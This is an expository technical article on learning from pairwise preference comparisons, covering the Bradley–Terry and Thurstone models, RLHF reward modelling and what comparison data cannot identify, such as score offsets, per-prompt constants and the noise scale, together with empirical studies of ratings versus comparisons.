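# Learning from preference comparisons: what differences between outcomes can and cannot identify

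## What does a comparison between two answers tell us?

Preference learning methods train AI systems on judgements about which of two outcomes is better. They are a standard step in making chatbots. People read a prompt and two candidate answers and pick the one they prefer, and the developer uses many such picks to change how the model responds. People don't have to score the answers, but the usual training method needs scores, so the developer infers them from the picks with a statistical model. The picks determine some features of those scores but not others, however many picks there are.

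*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, as its running example. In one PRISM prompt, the user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that the president is Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that the user should check a current source.

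Suppose an annotator rates both answers from 1 to 5, and gives the Zuma answer a 2 and the Ramaphosa answer a 4. The ratings show that the Ramaphosa answer did better, that it led by two points, and that it scored near the top of the scale. If the annotator only chooses between the answers, the record shows just that the Ramaphosa answer was preferred. An annotator who would have rated the Zuma answer 1 and the Ramaphosa answer 2 would produce the same record, and so would one who would have rated them 4 and 5.

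A score is the number that a model assigns to an outcome, which here is an answer. It is usually called a reward when a developer trains a system to maximise it. The 4 out of 5 is a scalar label, a number that a person gives to a single outcome. The choice is a comparison, which gives ordinal information, meaning which answer is better. Cardinal information also includes how much better it is. Ratings are cardinal only to the extent that annotators use the scale evenly, so that the step from 2 to 3 means the same as the step from 4 to 5.

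Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Suppose ten people compare the two answers and seven choose Ramaphosa. The share in the whole population might be a half or nearly nine tenths, but it is identifiable, because the sample is merely small and asking a few thousand more people would settle it. The quality of the winning answer is not identifiable from these votes. Even if everybody voted and the share were exactly 75 per cent, we would not know whether that answer is any good, and we could not find out from further votes between the same two answers.

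### A score, some noise and a choice

To infer scores from choices, we need a model of how scores produce choices. In the usual model, each answer has a fixed score, s(A) or s(B), that nobody observes. Each time someone compares the answers, the model adds random noise to each score to represent influences such as mood, a lapse of attention, or a detail the reader missed last time. The person picks the answer with the higher total, so A wins whenever the noise on B minus the noise on A is less than d = s(A) − s(B).

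How often that happens depends on the shape of the noise. Let both noises be independent draws from the standard extreme-value (or Gumbel) distribution, under which a draw falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). Hold the noise on A at t. Then B loses if its own noise stays below t + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−(t+d))). It remains to average this over all the values that t can take. With u written for e^(−t), the average is the integral of exp(−u·e^(−d)) · exp(−u) for u from zero to infinity, and this comes to 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Put the scores back in and the result is the Bradley–Terry model:

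P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If A has a score of 2.1 and B a score of 1.0, the difference is 1.1 and people choose A 75 per cent of the time. Doubling the difference to 2.2 raises the share to 90 per cent, and equal scores give 50 per cent. Scores of 102.1 and 101.0 also give 75 per cent, because the formula depends only on the difference.

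Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, collect more than twenty ways of arriving at this formula. They credit the extreme-value route to work of the 1960s, including a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh. I. J. Good's 1955 route shows that the model relies on a strong assumption, that odds multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B at three to one and B to C at two to one, they must prefer A to C at six to one.

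The idea of noisy totals is older than the formula. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that a person who compares the same two specimens on different occasions may give different verdicts. He assumed that the perceived excellence of a specimen, such as a handwriting sample, fluctuates around a most common value, and he defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In the simplest version, his Case V, all specimens fluctuate equally. The distance between two of them is then 1.4142 times the normal deviate that corresponds to the winner's share of the judgements. A share of 75 per cent puts them 0.95 apart, with the standard deviation of one specimen's fluctuations as the unit. Thurstone noted that the zero of the scale was arbitrary and suggested using one specimen as the origin.

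Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version in 1928, for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now named after them. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the normal and logistic versions usually give very similar fits, though the curve that turns score differences into probabilities (the link function) is an assumption in both.

### From choices to a trained model

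Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the formula to work. In the standard pipeline, which Liu and colleagues set out, the developer begins with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and from demonstrations of good answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developer then fits a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt x and a response y and puts out a score r(x, y). It is often a pretrained language model with a new final layer that produces a single number. Fitting it means finding the parameters under which the annotators' choices were most probable according to Bradley–Terry, that is, maximising the average of

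log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response))

where σ is the logistic function. The two rewards enter only through their difference, and Liu and colleagues draw the conclusion directly: pairwise data identify nothing about rewards except differences.

Last comes the policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions; for a language model, this means its probabilities over responses. The developer trains it to earn a high reward while staying near a reference model, typically the model from before this stage. The quantity to maximise is

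expected reward − τ × (divergence of the policy from the reference model)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training can push the policy towards responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measuring both against the reference model.

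*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought comparisons into deep reinforcement learning, using simulated robots and Atari games rather than text. The aim was to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a backflip by a robot with an inhuman body. Having a person give every reward was impractical, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. They took three to five seconds per pair on average, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach the backflip.

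Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because comparisons were easier for people to provide in some domains and equally useful for learning what people wanted. They also adjusted the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, since people still make errors when the difference is very large. Before training the policy, they shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero, noting that the position of the rewards was "underdetermined" by the data.

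### Why give up the numbers?

Ratings of two answers also give their order, while a comparison gives only the order. Processing data cannot add information to it, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality. In theory, then, collecting ratings and discarding what isn't needed should do at least as well as collecting comparisons.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that argument with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs. They gave each task to 100 people and randomly assigned each person to one of two versions. One version asked for numbers. The other showed the same questions in pairs and asked which had the larger answer. The researchers then converted the numbers into orderings by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted the errors in both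 versions.

| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, ratings converted to orderings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines (no true answer) | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
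| Frequencies of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results (no true answer) | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The converted ratings did worse on every task, and on city distances they were barely better than guessing. The two tasks without a true answer are weaker evidence, because "error" there means only that people disagreed, and a two-point gap on the taglines proves little. Still, the general pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that a comparison is a rating with some information removed. The theorem holds for one fixed set of data. Shah and colleagues suggest that people judge which of two distances is longer without first estimating each in miles, and this direct judgment is often more accurate.

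The median times, 31 seconds for comparisons and 70 for age estimates, are for a whole task, and people who see questions in pairs have fewer answers to give. If each of the ten photographs appeared in only one pair, a choice took about six seconds and an age estimate about seven, so comparing saved much less time per answer than per task.

Fewer errors per judgement do not guarantee better estimates of the underlying quantities, because each comparison contributes only one bit. Shah and colleagues showed that the estimation error shrinks at the same rate for comparisons and ratings as judgements accumulate, so which method is more accurate depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is, not on how many there are. They then estimated values for three of the tasks, using five workers for each method. Comparisons gave the smaller squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes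 (0.444 against 0.508), while ratings did slightly better for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358). Before scoring these estimates, the researchers rescaled every set of values, true and estimated, to run from −1 to 1, which they intended as a stand-in for knowledge of the domain. The comparisons required this step because choices alone do not determine where the scale begins or ends.

People also use rating scales differently, a problem that comparisons largely avoid. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgement, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of each annotator's scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. A 3 was therefore above average for one annotator and below average for another. When the annotators compared pairs instead, their rankings were closer to the group's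 consensus.

Whether comparisons save time depends on how many of them a project needs. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (Checco and Demartini, 2016), 600 online workers judged ten paintings by giving star ratings, by assigning any positive numbers they chose, and by comparing all 45 possible pairs. The comparisons took the longest, but when the workers saw the three resulting rankings without labels, 243 preferred the one from their comparisons, 107 the one from their stars, and 98 the one from their numbers. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants agreed with each other more when comparing captions than when rating them, but they were not significantly faster, perhaps because a comparison requires about twice as much reading.

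In the largest recent test with experts, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers judged answers that a language model had written to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. A lawyer compared answers for some tasks and, for others, scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. Rubric scoring is more elaborate than giving a plain rating. Comparisons put the answer of higher intended quality ahead 66.9 per cent of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2 per cent of the time. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes and the median rubric scoring took 4.73.

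Length may explain much of that advantage. The better answer was also the longer one in nearly every pair. Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answer so that it was longer than the excellent one, then showed 300 such pairs to lawyers who had judged the originals. The share choosing the excellent answer fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent. The researchers used a simple calculation to associate about two thirds of the original margin over chance with length. This doesn't prove bias, because a longer legal memo may be more thorough, and we can't tell from the choices alone whether the lawyers preferred length itself or thoroughness.

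Annotators can also combine scoring with comparison by scoring several outputs while viewing them together. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) tested this for machine translation, showing annotators one to four translations at a time. They were faster with two or more translations than with one, and most consistent with three.

The case for comparisons is weaker when the judges are AI models, which many developers now use in place of people. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers that a language model had already judged and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. The verdict flipped in about 35 per cent of direct comparisons, but in only 9 per cent of cases when the judge scored each answer separately. In another test, where both answers followed their instructions equally well, the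 judges declared a tie in 2 to 7 per cent of comparisons but gave identical scores 85 to 93 per cent of the time. Separate scores may therefore be steadier partly because they are too coarse to separate most answers. The judges were open models from the Llama and Qwen families that newer systems have since overtaken.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the same tendency in two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. When the models scored answers one at a time, the average gap between the two answers to a question was 0.19 and 0.36 points respectively on a ten-point scale, and neither model favoured one side significantly. When they compared the answers directly, they still picked winners, but on many questions where the scores were almost equal, the winner changed from one run to the next. A dataset with a single verdict per pair would not distinguish those wins from wins that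 every judge would repeat.

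## Why does adding a constant leave the data unchanged?

Take any set of scores and add the same number c to each of them. The difference between two answers A and B becomes

(s(A) + c) − (s(B) + c) = s(A) − s(B)

In the Bradley–Terry formula, choice probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged. The argument does not depend on the logistic curve, so it also applies to Thurstone's normal version and any other model in which choices depend only on differences in scores.

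Suppose three answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. People then choose A over B with probability 0.731, B over C with probability 0.731, and A over C with probability 0.881. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same three probabilities. Suppose people then compare each pair ten times, and A beats B seven times, B beats C eight times and A beats C nine times. The likelihood of a set of scores is the probability it gives to the results that occurred. Here it is a product of thirty factors: 0.731 fifteen times, 0.269 five times, 0.881 nine times and 0.119 once. Its logarithm is −14.53 for both sets of scores. Other results would change how often each factor appears, but the factors would still be the same for both sets, so the two sets have the same likelihood on every possible dataset.

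### Why more data does not help

Because shifted scores fit the data equally well, the best fit is a line of solutions. If the scores 2, 1, 0 are on the line, so are 2 + c, 1 + c, c for every c. More comparisons make the likelihood fall more steeply on either side of the line, but not along it. A larger network can represent more scoring functions, but the shifted copies of each one still fit equally well, and a better optimiser only reaches the line sooner.

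The constant that training settles on depends on the starting scores. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score and training takes plain gradient steps. When A beats B, the step raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount, so the total never changes. If all the scores start at 0, they still average 0 after a million comparisons, and if they start at 100, they still average 100.

A penalty on large scores does produce a single solution. If the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared scores, then shifting 2, 1, 0 by c gives

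(2 + c)² + (1 + c)² + c² = 5 + 6c + 3c²

which is smallest at c = −1. The fitted scores are then 1, 0 and −1, apart from a slight narrowing of the gaps if the penalty is weak. In Bayesian terms the penalty is a prior, a belief held before seeing the data, that scores lie near zero. A prior centred on 5 would give 6, 5 and 4 and explain the choices just as well. If the prior treats the scores as independent normal variables with the same mean and spread, the analyst's belief about their average is the same after the comparisons as before. The prior picks one solution from the line, and the analyst has learned nothing about where on the line the truth lies.

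### What a rating of 1114 means

The data don't determine where zero lies on the score scale, so statisticians set it by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, work with the strengths of sports teams, where a strength is e raised to the power of the score. Adding a constant to every score multiplies every strength by the same factor. They note that analysts usually fix this factor by making the strengths sum to 1 or giving one team a strength of 1.

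*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) allows any weighted sum of the scores to be set to zero, provided that the weights do not sum to zero. This requirement separates conventions, which only fix the constant, from factual claims about the outcomes. For example, the condition s(A) − s(B) = 0 has weights of 1 and −1. Adding a constant to every score does not change s(A) − s(B), so the condition would leave the constant undetermined. It would also mean assuming that A and B are equally good.

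Chess ratings are a practical example of such a convention. On the Elo scale, a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one, and a 100-point gap to an expected score of 64 per cent for the stronger player. The prediction is therefore the same for players rated 2800 and 2700 as for players rated 1300 and 1200.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, applies the same idea to language models by showing users answers from two models and having them vote for one. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch from Elo updates after each vote to a Bradley–Terry model, which made the ratings more stable. Its operators normally multiply the fitted scores by 400 and add 1000 to put them in the range of chess ratings. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls this "a purely cosmetic transformation".

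The public leaderboard has also used a fixed reference model. In one version, Mixtral 8x7B had a margin of error of zero because the operators had set its rating at exactly 1114, though its rank could still have been anywhere from 186th to 221st. The other models' margins give the uncertainty in their distance from Mixtral. A list fitted to the same votes without that reference point could have a different zero, so subtracting a rating on one list from a rating on the other would not show how far apart two models are.

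The choice of convention also affects how ratings change over time. Suppose a leaderboard keeps the average at 1000 and lists three models at 1100, 1000 and 900. If a new model enters 200 points above the best of them, the operators must subtract 75 from every rating to restore the average. The old models fall to 1025, 925 and 825, although no vote about them has changed. Fixing the rating of one reference model instead avoids this. Ratings can still move when new votes change the estimated gaps, as Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) warned users in May 2026, when the site began counting votes from a new source.

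A rating of 1200 therefore does not mean that a model answers a particular share of questions correctly, or that it is 20 per cent better than a model rated 1000. No point on the scale marks where a model becomes good enough to use. A model rated 1300 on a coding leaderboard and 1250 on a mathematics leaderboard is not necessarily better at coding, because each leaderboard has its own zero. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) lists this lack of comparability across tasks among the main limitations of existing rating systems.

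### Items that nobody compares

All of this assumes that a single constant is missing. In general, we can count the missing constants with a comparison graph, a network in which each point is an outcome and each link joins two outcomes that people have compared.

Suppose people compare A with B and B with C, and separately compare D with E. Let A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and let D and E have scores of 1 and 0. Adding 10 to the scores of D and E doesn't change the difference in scores for any comparison people made. The data are therefore equally consistent with E being better than A and with E being far worse.

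The scores of A, B and C can't shift relative to one another. With enough votes, we can infer from A's share of wins against B that A is 1 ahead, and from B's share against C that B is 1 ahead. A must then be 2 ahead of C, although nobody compared them. The same reasoning works along any chain of links, so each connected part of the graph has exactly one free constant. If the links form loops, the differences must also add up to zero around each loop, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out, and cyclic preferences violate this. The example has two free constants, and comparing C with D often enough would reduce them to one.

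*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) makes the same point using strengths instead of scores. If no comparison crosses between two groups, doubling every strength in one group, which adds 0.69 to each of its scores, leaves the likelihood unchanged. Chatbot rankings face this problem too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, notes that the Arena's ratings assume comparisons link every two models, directly or indirectly, and that a fragmented comparison graph can make the ratings unreliable.

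The free constants also appear in the curvature of the log-likelihood, which describes how quickly the fit gets worse as the scores move away from their best values. For two items that people compare n times, where one wins with probability p, define a weight w = n × p × (1 − p). For three items, the matrix of second derivatives, with its sign reversed, is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | w(AB) + w(AC) | −w(AB) | −w(AC) |
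| **B** | −w(AB) | w(AB) + w(BC) | −w(BC) |
| **C** | −w(AC) | −w(BC) | w(AC) + w(BC) |

This is a weighted graph Laplacian. Each diagonal entry adds up the weights of one item's links, and each of the other entries is minus the weight of a single link. If we move the three scores by small amounts a, b and c, the log-likelihood curves downwards in proportion to

w(AB)(a − b)² + w(AC)(a − c)² + w(BC)(b − c)²

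This is zero only if the values of the two outcomes in each linked pair change by the same amount. The flat directions of the likelihood are therefore those that add a constant to all the values within each connected part, and the constant can differ between parts.

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and each pair is compared 100 times, w(AB) and w(BC) are each 19.66 and w(AC) is 10.50. The top row of the matrix is then 30.16, −19.66 and −10.50, which adds up to zero, as every row does. A thousand times as many comparisons would multiply every entry by a thousand, and the rows would still add up to zero. If C is never compared with anything, w(AC) and w(BC) are zero, and so is the whole bottom row. There are then two flat directions, one that changes the scores of A and B by the same amount and one that changes only the score of C.

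### When one item always wins

Even in a connected graph, the best-fitting scores may not be finite. If A beats B in all ten comparisons, the log-likelihood is −1.27 when A leads by 2, −0.07 when it leads by 5 and −0.0005 when it leads by 10. It keeps rising as the lead grows, so no finite lead maximizes it. Fitting software will report whatever lead it had reached when it stopped. Butler and Whelan describe infinite or zero strengths as the usual reason such programs hit their step limit.

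In 1957, L. R. Ford showed that the estimates are finite exactly when, however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, we must be able to follow the arrows from any item to any other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that we can check this only after seeing the results, whereas we can check whether the graph is connected as soon as we know which pairs people will compare.

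An undefeated item can also leave the order of the others undetermined. Suppose A beats both B and C every time, and nobody compares B with C. The graph is connected through A, but A's lead over both is infinite, so the results don't determine whether B or C is better. Butler and Whelan call the fitted probability for such a pair "arbitrary", because every value from 0 to 1 fits equally well.

Unlike the missing constant, this problem usually goes away with more data. If A's true chance of beating B is 95 per cent, A wins all of ten comparisons about 60 per cent of the time, but all of a hundred less than 1 per cent of the time. One loss is enough to make the estimated lead finite. Until then, a prior keeps the estimate finite, and its influence fades as results accumulate.

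Reward models for language models would run into this problem constantly if they stored a separate score for each answer. Many preference datasets contain one pair of answers per prompt and one recorded choice, so every winner is undefeated. The gaps stay finite because the network uses the same weights for all the answers, and a feature that appears in the winning answer to one prompt and the losing answer to another gets a finite weight. If the network is flexible enough to fit every recorded choice, though, the gaps can keep growing until training stops.

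### How the shape of the graph affects accuracy

A barely connected comparison graph can also make the estimated scores less accurate. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) studied how the error depends on which pairs people compare. They assumed d items whose scores sum to zero and lie in a known range, n comparisons on pairs chosen in advance, and a known noise level. They calculated how the total squared error across items grows in the worst case. If scores could be arbitrarily far apart, the worst-case error would have no limit, for the same reason that an undefeated item has no finite score.

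| Shape of the comparison graph | Worst-case squared error, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Complete: every pair compared | d²/n |
| Star: every item compared with one central item | d²/n |
| Expander: few links per item but no bottleneck | d²/n |
| Path: each item compared only with its neighbours in a line | between d³/n and d⁴/n |
| Cycle: a path with its ends joined | between d³/n and d⁴/n |
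| Barbell: two fully compared halves joined by one link | between d³/n and d⁴/n |

No graph gives a better error rate than d²/n. If the number of items doubles, a complete graph needs about four times as many comparisons for the same error, while a path needs at least eight times as many.

A barbell of 20 items, with ten in each half, has 91 links: 45 inside each half and one between them. If we spread 9,100 comparisons evenly over these links, we have only 100 to estimate how one half compares with the other. In a complete graph of 20 items, about 4,800 of the 9,100 comparisons would be between the two halves. On a path of 20 items, we must add up 19 estimated gaps to compare the two ends, and their errors add up too.

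The second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian measures how well connected the graph is. The smallest is always zero because of the overall constant. The second is zero if the graph splits into two parts and very small if it almost splits. Shah and colleagues weight each link in the matrix by its share of the comparisons, and their upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to this second eigenvalue. In simulations, the error was lowest for the complete and star graphs and highest for the path and barbell. When few comparisons are available, they recommend an expander with few links per item, since a complete graph needs at least d(d − 1)/2 comparisons to cover every pair.

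The graph's shape matters much less if the aim is only to predict more comparisons of the same kind. Shah and colleagues showed that the error in these predictions is of order d/n for every connected graph. A model fitted to a barbell graph can therefore predict new votes well, because nearly all of them compare items within the same half, and still be badly wrong about how the two halves compare. Testing the model on more votes on the same pairs would hardly reveal the mistake.

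### One constant for every prompt

In RLHF, the items are answers to particular prompts, and annotators normally compare only answers to the same prompt. The comparison graph then falls into at least as many parts as there are prompts. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the resulting version of the shift proof. If we replace the reward r(x, y) by

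r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

then C(x) cancels from the difference between any two answers to prompt x, whatever function of the prompt C may be. This is the prompt constant.

Suppose a reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer from the first section at 1.1 and the Zuma answer at 0, and scores two birthday poems, written for another prompt, at 0.4 and −0.3. The better poem wins with probability 0.668, and the Ramaphosa answer wins with probability 0.750. If we add 50 to both poems' scores, neither probability changes, but both poems now score above both answers about the president. A dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves at least 10,000 such constants undetermined, and every new prompt adds another. To remove one of them, somebody would have to compare a poem with an answer about the president, or supply some other kind of information. *ResponseRank* (2025), which describes a method for learning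 the strength of preferences, makes the same point about whole domains. If annotators only compare poems with poems and code with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

Christiano and colleagues set the overall average reward to zero for their robots and games. This removes only one of these constants and leaves the relative levels of the prompts unchanged.

A trained reward model still gives every answer a definite number, so it must have some value for each prompt constant. A simple reward model might multiply each feature of the prompt and answer by a weight and add up the results. Liu and colleagues explain that comparisons identify only the combinations of weights that affect differences in reward. The length of the prompt is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and annotators' choices cannot affect its weight. That weight, which contributes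 to the prompt constant, keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training penalises large weights.

Answer length differs within a pair, so the comparisons can determine its weight. Suppose the weight is 0.5 per hundred words. Answers of 100 and 200 words to one prompt then score 0.5 and 1.0, and answers of 800 and 900 words to another score 4.0 and 4.5. Even the lower-scoring answer to the second prompt scores three points more than the higher-scoring answer to the first. The annotators' choices determined the 0.5, but no annotator judged that long answers to one prompt are better than short answers to another. That ranking comes from the model's design, which applies the same weight to every prompt. A different network could agree with this one on every pair annotators might see and still score the answers to the first prompt above the answers to the second.

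Large networks do produce big differences in score between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. It used HelpSteer2, a public dataset of answers that people rated for helpfulness. The share between prompts was −0.01 for the human ratings, which is zero within the error of the estimate, and 0.45, 0.53 and 0.64 for three reward models trained on pairwise preferences. Such differences matter whenever a developer ranks answers to different prompts in a single list.

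The researchers then replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction and scored the same answers again. The shares fell only slightly, to 0.44, 0.52 and 0.55, so most of the clustering must come from something shared by answers to the same prompt. Length explains little of the clustering, since removing its effect left shares of 0.44, 0.52 and 0.61.

These measurements don't prove that pairwise training causes the clustering, because three reward models trained on ratings also had shares of 0.34 to 0.57 on the same data. In theory, training on ratings should fix the constants. If people rate two answers 3 and 4 and the model scores them 53 and 54, the comparison loss is the same as if the scores matched the ratings exactly, but the squared error against the ratings is very large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski prove this difference between the two training objectives. But ratings correct a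 model's errors only on the prompts it trains on, so for a new prompt, even a model trained on ratings has to extrapolate the level from other prompts.

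## Can comparisons show how much better one answer is?

Comparisons don't determine the overall level of scores for a prompt, but they do constrain the gaps between answers to that prompt. How tightly depends on how consistently people choose. If their choices are perfectly consistent, comparisons identify only the order of the answers. Suppose everyone picks A over B, B over C and A over C, every time. If people simply pick the answer with the higher score, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce these choices, but so do 2, 1.9 and 0, or 2, 0.1 and 0. Applying any increasing function to the scores preserves their order and therefore the predicted choices, even if it stretches some gaps and shrinks others.

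Economists call scores of this kind ordinal utility. According to *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016), the idea took hold in the first half of the twentieth century, after Vilfredo Pareto argued that a theory of consumer demand needs only a ranking of the options. On that view, it makes no sense to say that somebody prefers hot chocolate to coffee more strongly than they prefer tea to herbal tea, because a ranking of drinks doesn't show how strong each preference is.

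A ranking is enough for a system that only has to pick the best of a few answers. RLHF also needs the sizes of the differences between their scores, because it maximises an average score. Suppose one policy always gives answer B, while another gives A half the time and C half the time. If A, B and C score 2, 1.9 and 0, the first policy averages 1.9 and the second averages 1. If B scores 0.1 instead, the first policy averages 0.1 and the second still averages 1. The better policy changes even though the ranking of the answers stays the same.

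### What inconsistent choices add

People do not always repeat their choices, as Thurstone noted and Davidson and Marschak (1958) observed in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*. This inconsistency makes the size of the gap between two answers measurable. If A beats B 75 per cent of the time and B beats C 90 per cent of the time, the gap between B and C is presumably larger, since noise reverses that preference less often.

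If we know the link function, we can say how much larger. Under the logistic curve, a share p corresponds to a gap of

s(A) − s(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is 1.10 for 75 per cent and 2.20 for 90 per cent. B's lead over C is then twice A's lead over B. Without any noise, both shares would be 100 per cent and the formula would give no finite gap for either pair. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) states the general point: a utility function whose differences govern random choices becomes immaterial once the choices are deterministic.

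This calculation assumes that noise affects every pair equally. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a counterexample, which Baccelli and Mongin retell. A boy can hardly decide between a pony and a plain bicycle, or between the pony and a better bicycle, but leans slightly towards the pony in the first case and the bicycle in the second. Yet he takes the better bicycle over the plain one without hesitation. If he chooses his slight favourite 55 per cent of the time in each close pair, the logistic formula predicts that he will choose the better bicycle over the plain one only 60 per cent of the time. He chooses consistently between the bicycles because they are easy to compare, so his consistency is little evidence of how much more he would enjoy the better one.

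### The unit of the scores is the noise

Even when noise does affect every pair equally, the choices do not show how large it is. Write b for the noise scale, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))/b))

If we multiply all the scores and the noise scale b by the same positive number, the ratio in the exponent stays the same. For example, scores of 20, 10 and 0 with a noise scale of 10 give the same shares as scores of 2, 1 and 0 with a noise scale of 1. We therefore cannot tell from the shares whether the answers differ greatly in quality and the judges are careless, or the answers differ slightly and the judges are careful.

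Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proves the equivalent result for normal noise. Comparisons cannot identify the average or variance of the noise. They also can't identify the correlation between the noise on different options, because anything that raises or lowers all the options together, such as the judge's mood, cancels out of the choice.

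The standard Bradley–Terry formula sets b to 1 by convention, just as it is conventional to set the average score to zero. In a fitted model, we can add 50 to every score without changing any prediction, but if we double every score and leave b at 1, a predicted share of 75 per cent becomes 90 per cent and the model no longer fits. Fitting therefore determines the size of the gaps, but only in units of noise. If a developer hires more careful annotators whose noise is half as large, the fitted gap between the same two answers will be 2.20 instead of 1.10.

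Noise may also differ between prompts. Annotators probably agree more about arithmetic than about poetry. Suppose the better of two poems wins 75 per cent of the time and the better of two answers to an arithmetic problem wins 99 per cent of the time. If the noise is the same for both prompts, the quality gap is 1.1 for the poems and 4.6 for the arithmetic answers. If judgements of poems are five times as noisy, the gap for the poems is 5.5, which is larger than the gap for the arithmetic answers. More votes on these two pairs would not show which assumption about the noise is correct.

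Each prompt then has a free factor as well as a free constant. The choices stay the same if we replace r(x, y) by

a(x) · r(x, y) + C(x)

for any positive a(x), provided that the noise scale for prompt x also changes by the factor a(x). Unlike the constant C(x), the factor a(x) changes the gaps between answers to a prompt, but not the ratios of those gaps. If A leads B by half as much as B leads C, this remains true whatever a(x) is. What we lose is the ability to compare a gap on one prompt with a gap on another.

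### How the answer depends on the link function

All these gaps come from the logistic curve. Yellott describes two alternatives, Thurstone's normal curve and the Laplace curve, which results when the noise on each option follows an exponential distribution. The unit is arbitrary, so to compare the curves fairly, the table gives each gap as a multiple of the gap that produces a 75 per cent share.

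| Share of choices won | Logistic | Normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.32 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 | 5.64 |
| 99.99% | 8.38 | 5.51 | 12.29 |

The logistic and normal curves nearly agree for win rates up to 90 per cent, then diverge. The gap that produces a 99.99 per cent win rate is 2.0 times the gap that produces 99 per cent under logistic noise, but only 1.6 times under normal noise. When an answer nearly always wins, the estimate of how much better it is therefore depends largely on the assumed curve.

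The assumption about noise can be tested in principle, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If we know how often A beats B and how often B beats C, each noise curve implies how often A should beat C. Suppose A beats B 73.1 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often. Under logistic noise we multiply the odds, which gives 88.1 per cent for A against C. Under normal noise we convert both shares to normal deviates of 0.616, add them and convert back, which gives 89.1 per cent. The Laplace curve gives 85.5 per cent.

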